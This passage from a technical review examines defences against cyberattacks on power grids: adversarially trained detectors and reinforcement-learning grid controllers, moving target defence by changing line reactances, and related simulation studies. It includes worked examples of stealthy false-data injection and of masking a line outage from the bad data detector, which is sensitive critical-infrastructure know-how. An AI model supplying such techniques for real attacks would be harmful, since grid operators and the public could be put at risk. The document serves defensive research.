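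Adversarial training performed worst in the most demanding tests. The 14-bus detector missed 47% of the attacks even after training on examples from the same search. In a 2025 comparison by Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (described in a later section), adversarially trained detectors had zero recall.

### Running cost and retraining

Adversarial training is practical because it changes only a model's weights. The trained model takes the same inputs and runs at the same speed, so a utility needs no new meters or line devices. Madabhushi and Dewri's simple network takes up 0.067 megabytes, small enough to run in a home, and makes a prediction in 14 milliseconds. The random forest in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* classifies a window in 0.3 milliseconds. By contrast, randomised smoothing and model pools run several classifications for each input, and physical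 MTD can raise the cost of generation.

Critics reply that training must be repeated whenever the grid changes. In the chronological tests on recorded traffic, performance generally declined as the test period moved later, even though the recordings cover only minutes. Shi and colleagues found that their repair method became less effective as the seasons changed. Market changes can also require retraining. Kortmann and Cramer's network predicts 24 hourly prices, but Germany's day-ahead market moved to quarter-hour intervals in October 2025, so a current version would need 96 outputs and new training data.

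Computing time is a minor part of this work for small models. The random forest trains in 0.8 seconds, and many small networks would still train quickly with a ten-step search, which takes eleven times as much computation. It takes more work to generate physically consistent attacks for the new measurement matrix H, reset the alarm threshold, and test the model again on clean and attacked data. A utility that buys its detector depends on the vendor for all of this.

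Frequent retraining also leaves less data for each model. Madabhushi and Dewri trained eleven successive versions of each network on three months of data and tested each on the following month. Adversarial training raised the simple network's average precision from 0.48 to 0.60 and the LSTM's from 0.59 to 0.77, but left the CNN-LSTM's unchanged at 0.89. The simple network had reached a precision of 0.85 in the main experiment, where it had up to two years of training data. The comparison is rough because the test periods differ, but it suggests that a short training window loses much of the benefit.

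Retraining on recent data can also teach a model to accept false readings. If an intruder has been falsifying readings undetected, those readings enter the new training set labelled "normal". Adversarial training then teaches the model to accept small variations of them too.

### Real data and invented attacks

Much of the data in these studies is real, including German electricity prices, household consumption and recorded network traffic. However, the researchers devised the attacks on prices, wind forecasts and household demand themselves, and the attacks in the recorded traffic came from staged sessions. A simulation can show that a model fails against a given method and that adversarial training reduces the failures, but not how often intruders would use that method or whether they could reach the inputs it requires.

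Simulated normal data has a similar limit. On the 14-bus system, the researchers drew the bus angles at random and calculated the readings from them. The detector learned to separate these readings from injections whose distribution the researchers had also chosen. On a real grid, angles depend on demand, weather and operators' decisions, so the two kinds of data might be easier or harder to tell apart.

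The share of attacks in the test data also affects how useful a detector looks. On average, over half of the readings in Madabhushi and Dewri's tests were attacks, and at that rate most alarms are correct. If only one minute in 10,000 belonged to an attack, a detector with a recall of 98.6% and a false alarm rate of 5% would raise about 500 false alarms for each real one. Operators would probably start ignoring it long before the first attack.

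## Grid controllers trained against a simulated opponent

Unlike a detector or forecaster, a controller makes decisions that change the grid it has to manage five minutes later. Mistakes can build up over hours, so researchers judge a controller largely by how long the grid keeps running. Adversarial training for controllers adds an opponent to the simulation. In most studies the opponent disconnects lines, while in a smaller group it falsifies the readings the controller acts on.

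### How a learned controller operates a grid

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. The agent cannot practise on a physical network, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out, so it practises in a simulator. Researchers who study transmission grids mostly use the open-source simulator Grid2Op.

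Each step in Grid2Op usually represents five minutes. The agent observes the flow on every line, the production and consumption at every node, and how long any line has been out of service. It can either switch connections inside a substation, which is cheap, or redispatch generators, which is expensive. Each substation has two busbars, and moving a line from one to the other redirects power without changing any generator's output. Redispatch raises the output of some generators and lowers that of others.

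A typical reward is

r = C − c while the grid runs, and r = 0 after a blackout

where c is the cost of the energy lost in the lines plus the cost of redispatch, and the constant C is large enough to keep r positive. Every step survived therefore adds to the total. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, its power moves to other lines, and those may overload in turn. The episode ends as soon as customers at any substation lose their supply.

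In the triangle grid of the earlier sections, customers draw 20 megawatts at bus 2 and 110 at bus 3, and the cheap generator at bus 1 supplies all of it. If line 1–3 fails, all 130 megawatts must travel along line 1–2. Suppose line 1–2 can carry only 100. The agent can take corrective action by raising the expensive generator at bus 3 to 30 megawatts after the failure, provided it does so before line 1–2 disconnects too. Or it can take preventive action by running that generator at 30 megawatts all the time, which costs an extra $900 an hour but requires no response when line 1–3 fails.

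### The Learning to Run a Power Network competition

The French transmission operator RTE started this series of contests in 2019 on a version of the IEEE 14-bus system with 20 lines. The organisers concluded in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) that learned switching was feasible but still far from optimal. The 2020 contests moved to a grid with 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The second 2020 contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, had a robustness track in which an opponent disconnected lines. Further editions ran until 2023, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

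*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the NeurIPS contest, which attracted over 300 participants. Each agent had to run the grid through 24 separate weeks that its designers had never seen. For each week, an agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that did nothing, and 80 for surviving the week, with up to 20 more points for cutting operating costs. The top three agents in the robustness track scored 59.26, 46.89 and 44.62, against about 25 for the organisers' rule-based system. No agent earned any cost points, and every agent failed to finish the same nine weeks, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is high.

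A contest of this kind gives evidence that a single laboratory's test cannot, because independent teams work on the same problem under the same rules. The hidden weeks exposed overfitting in one team's agent, which lost ten points between the practice data and the final test. Another team reached the top five in the robustness track without reinforcement learning, using only expert rules and simulations of possible switching actions. Every team in the top ten, including those that used reinforcement learning, simulated candidate actions before choosing one.

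In one December week, the opponent cut a very high-voltage line at 6 am while demand was rising. The winning agent, from the Chinese company Baidu, took 20 actions over the next four hours, some in combined sequences of three to five that the organisers considered too deep for human operators to study. It then failed after another attack that the organisers thought a human could most probably have handled. They concluded that such a system was better suited to assisting operators than to replacing them.

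### Training against an opponent with fixed rules

Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, designed the opponent for the robustness track. It could disconnect one of ten lines, all of which already went out of service at times for maintenance. It attacked at most once every 24 hours, at a random time, and each outage lasted four hours. It chose the line at random but was more likely to choose one carrying more than its usual load, which made its attacks dangerous but hard to predict.

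Omnes and colleagues then ran agents from both 2020 contests with and without the opponent. The first contest had no opponent, so its agents had not trained against one. The NeurIPS agents' scores differ slightly from those on the leaderboard because they come from a new run.

| Agent | Opponent in training | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS winner (Baidu) | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
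| NeurIPS second place (Huawei) | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| NeurIPS third place | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Earlier contest, also Baidu | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Rule that only reconnects lines | No | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The agent trained without the opponent lost 39 points to it, while the two best NeurIPS agents lost 10 to 12. This suggests that training against the opponent helped, but Omnes and colleagues acknowledged that they had only one strong agent from the earlier contest for comparison. The NeurIPS agents also had other advantages. They came from a later contest with more than three times as many submissions, and the winner had gained ten points from a change in its training algorithm.

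Under the N−1 rule, a grid should keep running normally after losing any single line or power station, which is why control rooms run the contingency analysis described earlier. To test whether the agents had learned to prepare for such losses, Omnes and colleagues switched off the opponent. At every step they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked for overloads, giving 95% of the weight to the worst fifth of cases.

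The winning agent was the best prepared in almost every week. Whichever of the ten lines failed, an overload was less likely under its control than under the rule that only reconnects lines. The agents in second and third place did no better than that rule, probably because they relied on correcting problems after they occurred. So training against the same opponent produced clear preventive behaviour in only one of the three agents.

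### Training against an opponent that learns

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed rules with a second agent whose reward is the negative of the controller's. This opponent also only disconnects lines and does not falsify the controller's observations. It can attack about a sixth of the lines, at most once every 50 steps (a little over four hours). Its targets exclude any line whose loss causes an immediate blackout, since no controller could be expected to survive that.

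The opponent defeated several agents that had won or placed in the contests. The KAIST agent, which won the first 2020 contest, survived 738 steps on average without attacks and 35 with them. The NeurIPS winner, which had trained for a contest with an opponent, lasted all 864 steps (three days) without attacks and only 7 with them. Even the contest's own method of choosing lines to attack cut its survival to 155 steps here, possibly because attacks could come several times a day instead of once. Robustness to the training opponent was therefore a poor predictor of robustness to one that attacked more often or chose its targets better.

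Pan and colleagues then hardened the KAIST agent. In principle, the controller and the opponent should train in turn until neither can improve, which is the min-max problem with reward in place of loss. They instead kept one trained opponent fixed, because earlier work had found that alternating training converged slowly and added no robustness. They trained the controller for 100 rounds without attacks and 100 more with them. The table shows the average number of steps survived out of 864, with the reward in brackets. An agent that does nothing on an unattacked grid earns a reward of 0.

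| Opponent in training | No attack | Attacks favouring loaded lines | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 (41.2) | 44 (−72.9) | 46 (−76.5) |
| Random line | 746 (42.2) | 141 (−51.4) | 24 (−85.7) |
| Favouring loaded lines | 776 (44.9) | 108 (−54.9) | 39 (−82.8) |
| Learned | 864 (56.3) | 419 (−16.3) | 333 (−39.0) |

Training against the learned opponent also helped against weaker ones, but training against random opponents gave no protection against the learned one. With the hardened agent in control, the grid still blacked out after about 28 hours on average, and the agent's reward under attack remained well below zero. The agent also faced the same opponent it had trained with, and the researchers did not train a new one against it, as an adaptive attacker would.

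In one example, the researchers cut the line between substations 9 and 10 for both the original agent and the hardened one. One step later, the hardened agent had spread the load over other lines, while the original agent had let the line between substations 4 and 5 overload. By the sixth step, half an hour after the attack, the overload had destabilised the original agent's grid. That grid soon blacked out, but the hardened agent kept its own running.

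Unlike the detectors in the previous section, the hardened controller also performed better when there were no attacks, and it was the only controller to finish all ten test scenarios. This may be because cutting a line physically changes the grid, so the right response is the same whether the line was lost to an attack, a storm or a repair. Training on falsified data doesn't give a detector practice that is useful without attacks. Longer training is a less likely explanation for the controller's improvement, because the agents trained against random opponents improved much less.

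*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) represents cyberattacks with an opponent that acts repeatedly. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) focuses on control quality and speed instead. It uses a neural network to predict the overload risk of each possible action and narrow the choice to a few. Specialised methods still performed better on the largest grid.

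### What the contests leave out

The simulator models protection only as a rule that disconnects a line after a long overload. Real relays can act within a fraction of a second and sometimes trip the wrong line, which a five-minute step cannot represent. The contests also scored agents that acted alone, with no operator to reject a bad action. In a more realistic arrangement, the agent recommends an action and gives its predicted effect, and a dispatcher accepts it, asks for an explanation or looks for another action.

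The largest security limitation is that the agents received complete and accurate grid data at every step. They also simulated candidate actions from these data, so an intruder who falsified them would mislead both the agent and the check on its decisions. Surviving line losses therefore does not show that an agent can withstand falsified readings, which operators' N−1 planning does not cover either.

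### Controllers given falsified readings

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a switching agent on the 14-bus system without changing the grid itself. They compared three sources of false input:

- Random faults blank or distort one reading at a time, for half an hour on average.
- A gradient-based attack changes readings by up to 10% at every step to make the agent's best action look worse.
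- A learned attacker decides when to strike. It can blank or hugely inflate up to three readings, or use changes of up to 10% to push the agent towards a particular action.

The agent kept over 90% of its reward and survival time in most tests with random faults and under the gradient-based attack, but less than 30% against the learned attacker. The gradient-based attack changed fewer than two of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 53 for the learned attacker. It was probably weaker because it targeted the agent's preference at each moment without accounting for how the grid would develop afterwards. The learned attacker's advantage may be smaller in practice, because a bad data detector would often catch a blank or hugely inflated reading. Tjhay and colleagues did not test adversarial training.

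Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a controller on falsified readings. Their agent sets inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour on the IEEE 123-bus distribution network to keep every voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 of its nominal value. The attacker could shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1, the full width of that range, so a bus at the bottom of the range could appear to be at the top. Attacks started after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes, because strong attacks from the start can make learning unstable. The table covers 50 simulated days, and a violation is one bus outside the range for one hour.

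| Training | Reward, no attack | Violations under FGSM | Violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| FGSM | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| PGD | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent had 650 violations even without an attack. Training on PGD removed every violation under both attacks, while the agent trained on FGSM still had 257 under PGD. Both kinds of training slightly improved the reward on clean data. The controller may have learned to rely more on the previous settings of its devices, which it receives as input and the attacker could not alter. The test attacks were the same two types used in training, with the same limit. Zero violations under PGD, which is a gradient-based attack, does not show that the agent would withstand a learned attacker. In Tjhay and colleagues' experiment on a different kind of controller, a gradient-based attack did the least damage.

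### Batteries in buildings

CityLearn is a simulator in which agents decide when buildings charge and discharge their batteries, based on weather, prices and past consumption. In the master's thesis *The ART of CityLearn*, Broda-Milian (2024) tested adversarial training in this simulator with an opponent that alters the agent's observations. Unlike Pan and colleagues, Broda-Milian alternated between training the opponent and training the agent.

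The limit on the opponent was hard to set. When it was too loose, the agent learned never to use the battery. No attacker could make that policy worse, but it was useless to the owner. When the limit was too tight, the opponent had no effect. The best agent was trained with a limit between the two, and was trained on random changes before the opponent started to learn.

This hardened agent was almost unaffected by a learned attacker it had not faced in training, and it lost less performance than an ordinary agent under white-box gradient attacks. However, it performed worse without attacks, so under some attacks the building still used more electricity than with the ordinary agent. Attacks could still change the hardened agent's decisions. One attack designed to be hard to detect altered 44.7% of its actions, compared with 39.0% of the ordinary agent's, but the hardened agent's altered actions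 did less harm. The hardened agent relied more on the time of day, which its opponent could not alter, and less on the battery's charge. An intruder who could change the clock might therefore undo some of the gain.

Broda-Milian did not recommend this training as a general defence against white-box attacks in CityLearn. Restricting the agent to about 20 fixed charging and discharging levels was simpler and worked better. The restricted agent was much more robust than agents that could choose any value, and it performed about as well without attacks. An agent trained with the same algorithm but free to choose any value was also fragile, which suggests that the fixed levels explain the robustness. These results measure a building's costs and demand peaks, not blackout risk, because CityLearn does not simulate the wider grid.

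### No rotation of controllers

None of these studies applies MTD to a learned controller, since each trains one policy and leaves it in place. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) instead uses a learned policy to operate MTD for a virtual power plant, a group of small energy resources run as one. The policy chooses the defensive changes and updates its estimate of the attacker as it goes, but no defence protects the policy itself.

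Pan and colleagues' results suggest that rotating controllers would help little against line cutting. An opponent trained only on the KAIST agent also caused early blackouts for two agents trained with different algorithms, apparently because it had learned which lines were critical to the grid. The more robust of these two agents switched between two policies, using whichever had the higher predicted reward. It lasted 98 steps against this opponent, compared with 18 for the KAIST agent. That might be a reason to try a pool of controllers, although this agent differed from the KAIST agent in many other ways.

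Rotation can help more against falsified readings, because those attacks depend on how a particular policy responds. In one of Broda-Milian's attacks, the intruder trained an imitation of the agent on a full year of hourly data about its inputs and actions, then used the imitation to find damaging changes to the readings. An operator who replaced the controller every month would leave the intruder far less to learn from, provided each new policy behaved differently from the last.

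## Simulations of changing line reactances and rotating models

Researchers have tested moving target defence mostly on detectors of falsified readings. In the most complete test, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how well their voting pool of detectors, described earlier, and changes in line reactance catch adversarial false data, both separately and together.

### Set-up of the 2025 study

Chen and colleagues simulated the IEEE 14-, 30- and 118-bus test systems. For each set of normal readings, they drew the load at every bus at random between 80% and 120% of its usual value, set the generators to meet the load at the lowest cost, and added meter noise. To make a stealthy injection, they shifted the angles at up to half the buses by random amounts.

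The base detector is a plain neural network with three hidden layers. It labels each set of readings, 54 numbers on the 14-bus system under the linear model, as normal or attacked. The researchers trained it on 5,000 normal sets and 5,000 injections with a typical angle shift of 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees. They then made ten copies of it, called student models, to form a voting pool. They randomly altered each copy's weights by up to 10% and retrained each student on its own 10,000 examples, with a typical shift between 0.05 and 0.3 radians. They also varied how many of the ten went through adversarial training.

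The attacker knew the base detector and the measurement matrix H. An adapted Carlini-Wagner search started from an injection that the base detector caught and turned it into adversarial false data by changing only the angles that the attacker was already falsifying. The researchers generated 1,000 of these attacks for each of four injection sizes.

### Recall, preparation time and generation cost

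The table gives results on the 14-bus system for the smallest injections, which were the hardest to detect. The angle is the principal angle, in radians, that the researchers required between the old and new grids. Preparation is the computing time needed before each change of models or settings.

| Defence | Recall | Preparation | Rise in optimal power flow cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of ten, six adversarially trained | 0.942 | 3,832 s | None |
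| Reactance change alone, angle 0.4 | Above 0.99 | None | 1.6% |
| Reactance change, angle 0.4, with one retrained detector | Above 0.99 | 19 s | 1.6% |
| Reactance change, angle 0.35, with a pool of ten | Above 0.99 | 1,092 s | 0.96% |
| Reactance change, angle 0.15, with a pool of ten, one adversarially trained | Above 0.99 | 1,551 s | 0.1% |

If the reactance change is large enough, the ordinary bad data detector catches these attacks without machine learning. With the learned models, a smaller and cheaper change is enough. Suppose a grid serves 50,000 megawatts at an average cost of $40 per megawatt-hour. Generation then costs $2 million an hour. If the percentages from the 14-bus system carried over, the large change would cost $32,000 an hour and the small one $2,000. The saving would pay for a lot of computing, but nobody has shown that the percentages hold on a grid of that size.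 The researchers also left out the price of the D-FACTS devices, reasoning that MTD uses devices already in place, but a utility without them would have to buy them.

Without any reactance change, the pool improved as the researchers added models and adversarially trained more of them, but the gains levelled off at about six adversarially trained models out of ten. Each adversarially trained model added 460 seconds of preparation. Voting with a pool of ten took only 0.000125 seconds per set of readings, about nine times as long as a single detector.

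Preparation takes longer on larger grids. On the 118-bus system, a pool of ten takes 2,826 seconds under the linear model, and each adversarially trained member adds 783 seconds, so a pool with one such member takes about an hour. Under the full nonlinear equations, it takes about 94 minutes. An operator who changes the reactances every hour would have to start the next pool before finishing the current one, or train the students on several machines at once. Training them in parallel should be easy because the students do not depend on one another.

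### Where the gain comes from

The small reactance change did little by itself. At an angle of 0.15, the bad data detector caught only 9% of the adversarial attacks on 14 buses, 2% on 30 buses and 5% on 118. If the bad data detector and the stronger pool had caught attacks independently, their combined recall on 14 buses would have been

1 − (1 − 0.942) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.947

but the measured figure is above 0.99, with only one adversarially trained student instead of six. Most of the extra recall must therefore come from something other than the residual. The likeliest source is the new base detector, which the researchers retrained on readings from the changed grid before making the students. The attacker had optimised against the old base detector, and the new students are further from it than the old ones were.

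If so, an operator might get much of the benefit by training a new base detector from scratch and leaving the reactances alone, at no generation cost. None of the strategies in the table tests this, because the pool without a reactance change is derived from the same base detector that the attacker had studied.

Recall above 0.99 also depends on how Chen and colleagues generated the attacks. They put D-FACTS devices on seven lines of the 14-bus system, which leaves at least six directions of injection invisible to the bad data detector, as the earlier analysis of incomplete MTD showed. They chose the falsified buses at random, and few random choices would stay within these directions. If the paper numbers the lines in the usual MATPOWER order, no device is on a line that reaches bus 3 or bus 10, and one is on the only line to bus 8. An attacker who shifts the angle at any one of these buses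 alone would pass the bad data detector whatever the device settings, and only the learned models could then detect the attack.

Larger injections were easier to detect. The pool's recall rose as the typical shift increased from 0.05 to 0.3, and the combination's recall stayed above 0.99. The attacker also had to give up more of the original injection to hide a larger one, so even the attacks that evaded detection did less of what the attacker wanted.

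### Comparison with other defences

Chen and colleagues compared their combination with other defences on all three grids. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first network's probabilities instead of on plain labels. Gradient masking hides the gradients that an attacker would follow. The last column gives accuracy on a mixture of normal readings and ordinary stealthy injections, as a range across the three grids.

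| Defence | Recall, 14 buses | Recall, 30 buses | Recall, 118 buses | Accuracy on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.945–0.974 |
| Gradient masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.962–0.979 |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.895–0.948 |
| Adversarial training, Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.913–0.989 |
| Randomised weights | 0.880 | 0.918 | 0.798 | 0.968–0.978 |
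| Earlier pool method from image research | 0.844 | 0.723 | 0.915 | Above 0.99 |
| Reactance change alone, angle 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.214–0.582 |
| Reactance change with pool | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

The defences faced attackers with different knowledge, so the zeros are less conclusive than they look. The attacker knew the static defences' current weights and optimised directly against the deployed model. For the pool, the attacker knew only the base detector from which the students came. For the combination, the attacker knew the old H and the old base detector, both of which the operator had since replaced.

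Chen and colleagues assume that the operator replaces the models and settings before an attacker can learn them, which is reasonable if replacement is fast enough and the new parameters stay secret. But the comparison then mixes the quality of the defence with the age of the attacker's information. An attacker would also have the wrong model when facing a static adversarially trained model whose weights never leaked. Randomly changing a model's weights gave recall of 0.80 to 0.92, so much of the gap between 0 and 0.94 probably reflects what the attacker knew. Attacking the static models with outdated information and the pool with current information would separate the two effects. The next section covers attacks on the pool with current information.

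The recalls of 0 have another weakness. The search looks for a small change but sets no upper limit on its size. An attacker with enough freedom can drive the recall of every static detector to zero by cancelling the injection, since any detector that accepts normal readings will accept the restored ones. The important measure is how much of the injection survives, but the comparison reports only recall. From a recall of 0, we can't tell whether adversarial training forced the attacker to give up most of the injection or hardly any of it.

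The table is still good evidence for the narrower claim that adversarial training did not stop an intruder who had stolen the current detector from finding readings that pass. Operators who rely on a static model should plan for that case.

### False alarms per day

An operator also needs to know how often the combined defence would raise a false alarm. The paper reports accuracy above 0.99 on ordinary data, but this figure covers both normal readings and plain attacks, and the paper does not give separate error rates for the two.

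Changing reactances alone scored 0.214 on the 30-bus system. A bad data detector seldom raises an alarm on normal readings, so it should classify nearly all of them correctly. If the score is ordinary accuracy, normal readings can therefore have made up at most about a fifth of the data. An overall error of 1% could then mean a false alarm rate of nearly 5%, if all the errors fell on normal readings, but the rate could just as well be 0.1%.

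The number of alarms also depends on how often the detector runs, which the paper does not specify. The table assumes one decision per scan and shows three possible intervals between scans. Five minutes is the spacing of the data in the event-triggered study described below, one minute is how often PJM ran its state estimator in 2012, and five seconds is a typical interval between meter readings.

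| Assumed scan interval | Decisions per day | Alarms at 0.1% | Alarms at 1% | Alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 288 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 14 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 1.4 | 14 | 72 |
| 5 seconds | 17,280 | 17 | 173 | 864 |

Three false alarms a day might be tolerable if each takes a few minutes to check. At 14 a day, operators would need a quick automatic way to dismiss most of them, and at 173 the detector would be useless as an alarm.

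These defences would probably do worse on a real grid than in simulation. Chen and colleagues drew their test readings from the same distribution as the training readings. They argue that real load profiles would give similar results because their detector processes each set of readings separately and ignores their order in time. But the pattern of real loads across buses also changes with the season, and a detector can misclassify an unfamiliar pattern as an attack. Lakshminarayana and colleagues list a higher false alarm rate, computing time and memory use as drawbacks of rotating models.

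### Moving the grid only after an alarm

Xu, Higgins and colleagues (2022), in *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack*, tested the event-triggered form of MTD described earlier, in which an alarm from a learned detector triggers a move to check it. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it only on normal readings, in sequences of six consecutive sets, so it reconstructs normal sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

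1. Search for the voltages that best explain the latest readings as a normal state of the grid. The difference between these and the estimated state is the suspected attack.
2. Choose reactances that would expose the suspected attack, and every other attack close to it, with a probability of 98% if the devices allow.
3. Among settings that achieve this, prefer those that an attacker watching the meters is least likely to notice.
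4. Apply the settings, wait for the next state estimation, and let the bad data detector decide.

Step 2 must allow for the right amount of error. If the region around the suspected attack is too small, the real attack may lie outside it. If its radius is larger than the attack, the region includes the case of no attack, which nothing can expose, so the optimisation has no useful worst case. Xu and colleagues chose a radius of 0.01, about the average error of their estimates.

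They tested the scheme on the 14-bus system with the full nonlinear equations and four months of load and solar data. Every line had a D-FACTS device that could change its reactance by up to 50%. They compared the scheme with two versions of periodic MTD, which changes reactances at every state estimation. One version maximises the rank of the combined old and new matrices, and the other, described in an earlier section, protects against the worst possible attack.

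| Scheme | Caught, small attack at one bus | Caught, large attack at three buses | Cost rise with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic, maximum rank | 71.9% | 99.8% | 0.171% |
| Periodic, worst-case design | 90.0% | 100% | 0.628% |
| After an alarm, worst-case design | 74.0% | 100% | 0.059% |
| After an alarm, aimed at the suspected attack | 75.5% | 100% | 0.005% |

The scheme costs less than a hundredth as much as the periodic worst-case design. On the illustrative grid, which spends $2 million an hour on generation, that would be $100 an hour instead of about $12,600. However, the scheme detects a smaller share of small attacks, because the line reactances don't change if the learned detector misses the attack. Aiming the change at the suspected attack also makes it harder for the attacker to notice. The attacker missed between 35% and 81% of the aimed changes, depending on the attack,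 but noticed every change made under the other designs.

Xu and colleagues set the detector's threshold to give false alarms on 8% of the normal readings in their validation data. The rate was 12.84% on the test data, because the loads and solar output differed from those in training. Many of the false alarms came at night, which the researchers attribute to irregular electricity use. The detector would have needed a false alarm rate of at least 25% to catch 90% of every type of attack.

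The check after each move cut the false alarm rate from 12.84% to 1.84%. With readings every five minutes, false alarms would fall from 37 a day to about five. The remaining rate is close to the 2% that the researchers had allowed the bad data detector. The grid would still change line reactances unnecessarily 37 times a day, more often than under an hourly schedule, although each change would last only until the next check. These changes could add wear to the devices, which the study does not cover.

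Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know which patterns over time the autoencoder has learned. They tested random injections at one to three buses, without adversarial changes designed to fool the autoencoder. The 75.5% in the table could therefore be much lower if an attacker had a copy of the autoencoder. Chen and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier work that combined learning with physical MTD.

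### Adapting a detector to a changed grid

Chen and colleagues used meta-learning to shorten the retraining that each reactance change requires. The method treats each grid setting as a separate task i with its own loss Lᵢ and searches for starting weights w that work well after a short adaptation:

min over w of Σ Lᵢ(w − α∇Lᵢ(w))

The term in brackets is the result of one training step of size α on task i. Ordinary training on all the settings would look for a single set of weights that does reasonably well on all of them. Meta-learning looks for starting weights that do well after a few training steps on a small set of new examples, even if they do badly on every setting before those steps.

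Preparation on the 14-bus system took 1,551 seconds, of which adapting the base detector took only 19. Making the ten students took 1,072 seconds, or about 107 each, and adversarially training one of them took the remaining 460. Faster adaptation therefore saves little time unless it also reduces the number of students. It helps more when the operator uses a single retrained detector, or when a line fails without warning and there has been no time to prepare a pool.

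*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) describes a detector that needs no retraining when the grid's layout changes. In tests on attacks generated by neural networks, a detector trained on raw readings from up to ten layouts of the 14-bus system had an F1 score of only about 0.5 on layouts it had not seen, while a detector built around the residual scored about 0.99. The residual-based detector still scored 0.992 with one training layout and ten labelled examples of each class, and it averaged over 0.98 on each of four test systems.

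The poor result for raw readings supports retraining after every change, since training on more layouts did not solve the problem. The good result for the residual seems to depend on the attack readings leaving little residual energy. If so, an attacker might remove this difference from normal readings by adding realistic meter noise to the generated ones.

### Locating a disguised line outage

A coordinated attack hides a line outage behind falsified readings. The operator then runs the grid as if the line still carried power, and other lines may overload. *Localization of Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids Using Moving Target Defense* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Teng, 2022) combines reactance changes with a neural network that identifies the disconnected line.

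They distinguished attacks by how much of the outage each one hides. A partial mask makes the readings fit the grid model again but leaves the angles that the outage produced. A neural network can learn which angles go with which lost line, so it can locate the outage without MTD. A stronger attacker adds a stealthy injection that distorts the angles, so they no longer match the lost line. A full mask restores all the readings to their values before the outage, so no method can find the line from those readings alone.

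The triangle grid shows how changing a reactance helps. All three lines have a reactance of 0.1, and the flows f12, f13 and f23 are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. When the intruder cuts line 2–3, the flows become 0.2, 1.1 and 0, and the residual rises to 0.52, far above the threshold of 0.026. For a partial mask, the intruder uses the other two lines to calculate the angle difference between buses 2 and 3 as 0.1 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.09. An intact line would carry 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9, so the intruder reports a flow of 0.9 on the cut line. The loop condition holds again, and the bad data detector raises no alarm.

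Now suppose the operator has raised the reactance of line 1–3 to 0.12. The true angle difference after the cut is 0.12 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.112, so the false reading should be 1.12. An intruder with the old values still reports 0.9, which leaves a residual of 0.12, more than four times the threshold. A full mask calculated from the old values also fails, because it produces the old flows of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, which leave a residual of about 0.086 on the changed grid.

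The operator needs at least one D-FACTS device on every loop, because the intruder uses the reactances around a loop to calculate the mask. When the operator uses as few devices as possible, the lines without devices connect all the buses without forming a loop. This takes one device on the triangle and seven on the 14-bus system.

The neural network then locates the outage by classifying each line separately as out or in service, because several lines may be out at once and the 20 lines of the 14-bus system have about a million possible combinations. The researchers trained it on falsified readings from the changed grid, labelled with the lines that were out, and used meta-learning to adapt it after each change to the grid. They reported that the method located outages effectively under the stronger masks, which learning alone could not do.

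The full mask in this study depends on the intruder calculating the flows from a model of the grid. An intruder who controls every meter could instead record the readings after a move and replay them once the line is out, without knowing the reactances. The replayed readings would look genuine until the operator's next move, when they would fail to change as they should. The time between moves therefore matters even against an intruder who has no model of the grid.

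### Randomising an address on the network

Moving target defence can also change the data a detector sees without changing the grid or the detector. In the doctoral thesis *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology), Sánchez Collado (2026) tried this on detectors that inspect network messages. The messages used Modbus TCP, an old and common industrial protocol in which an address field identifies the device. A random forest had learned to rely heavily on that field, so changing the address could mislead it. Sánchez Collado randomised the address on each connection to make the field less useful as evidence. In a working system, a gateway would translate the random address back to the real one, so the equipment could run unchanged.

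The thesis measures each feature's influence on the forest with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The influence of message length rose from 0.002 to 0.014, and that of the data values from 0.005 to 0.009. The influence of the address fell only from 0.021 to 0.019, and the address remained the most influential feature. The thesis describes this as a collapse, which these figures do not support.

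| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy with random addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99% | 95% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% |
| Isolation forest | 87% | 47% |
| One-class support vector machine | 48% | 26% |

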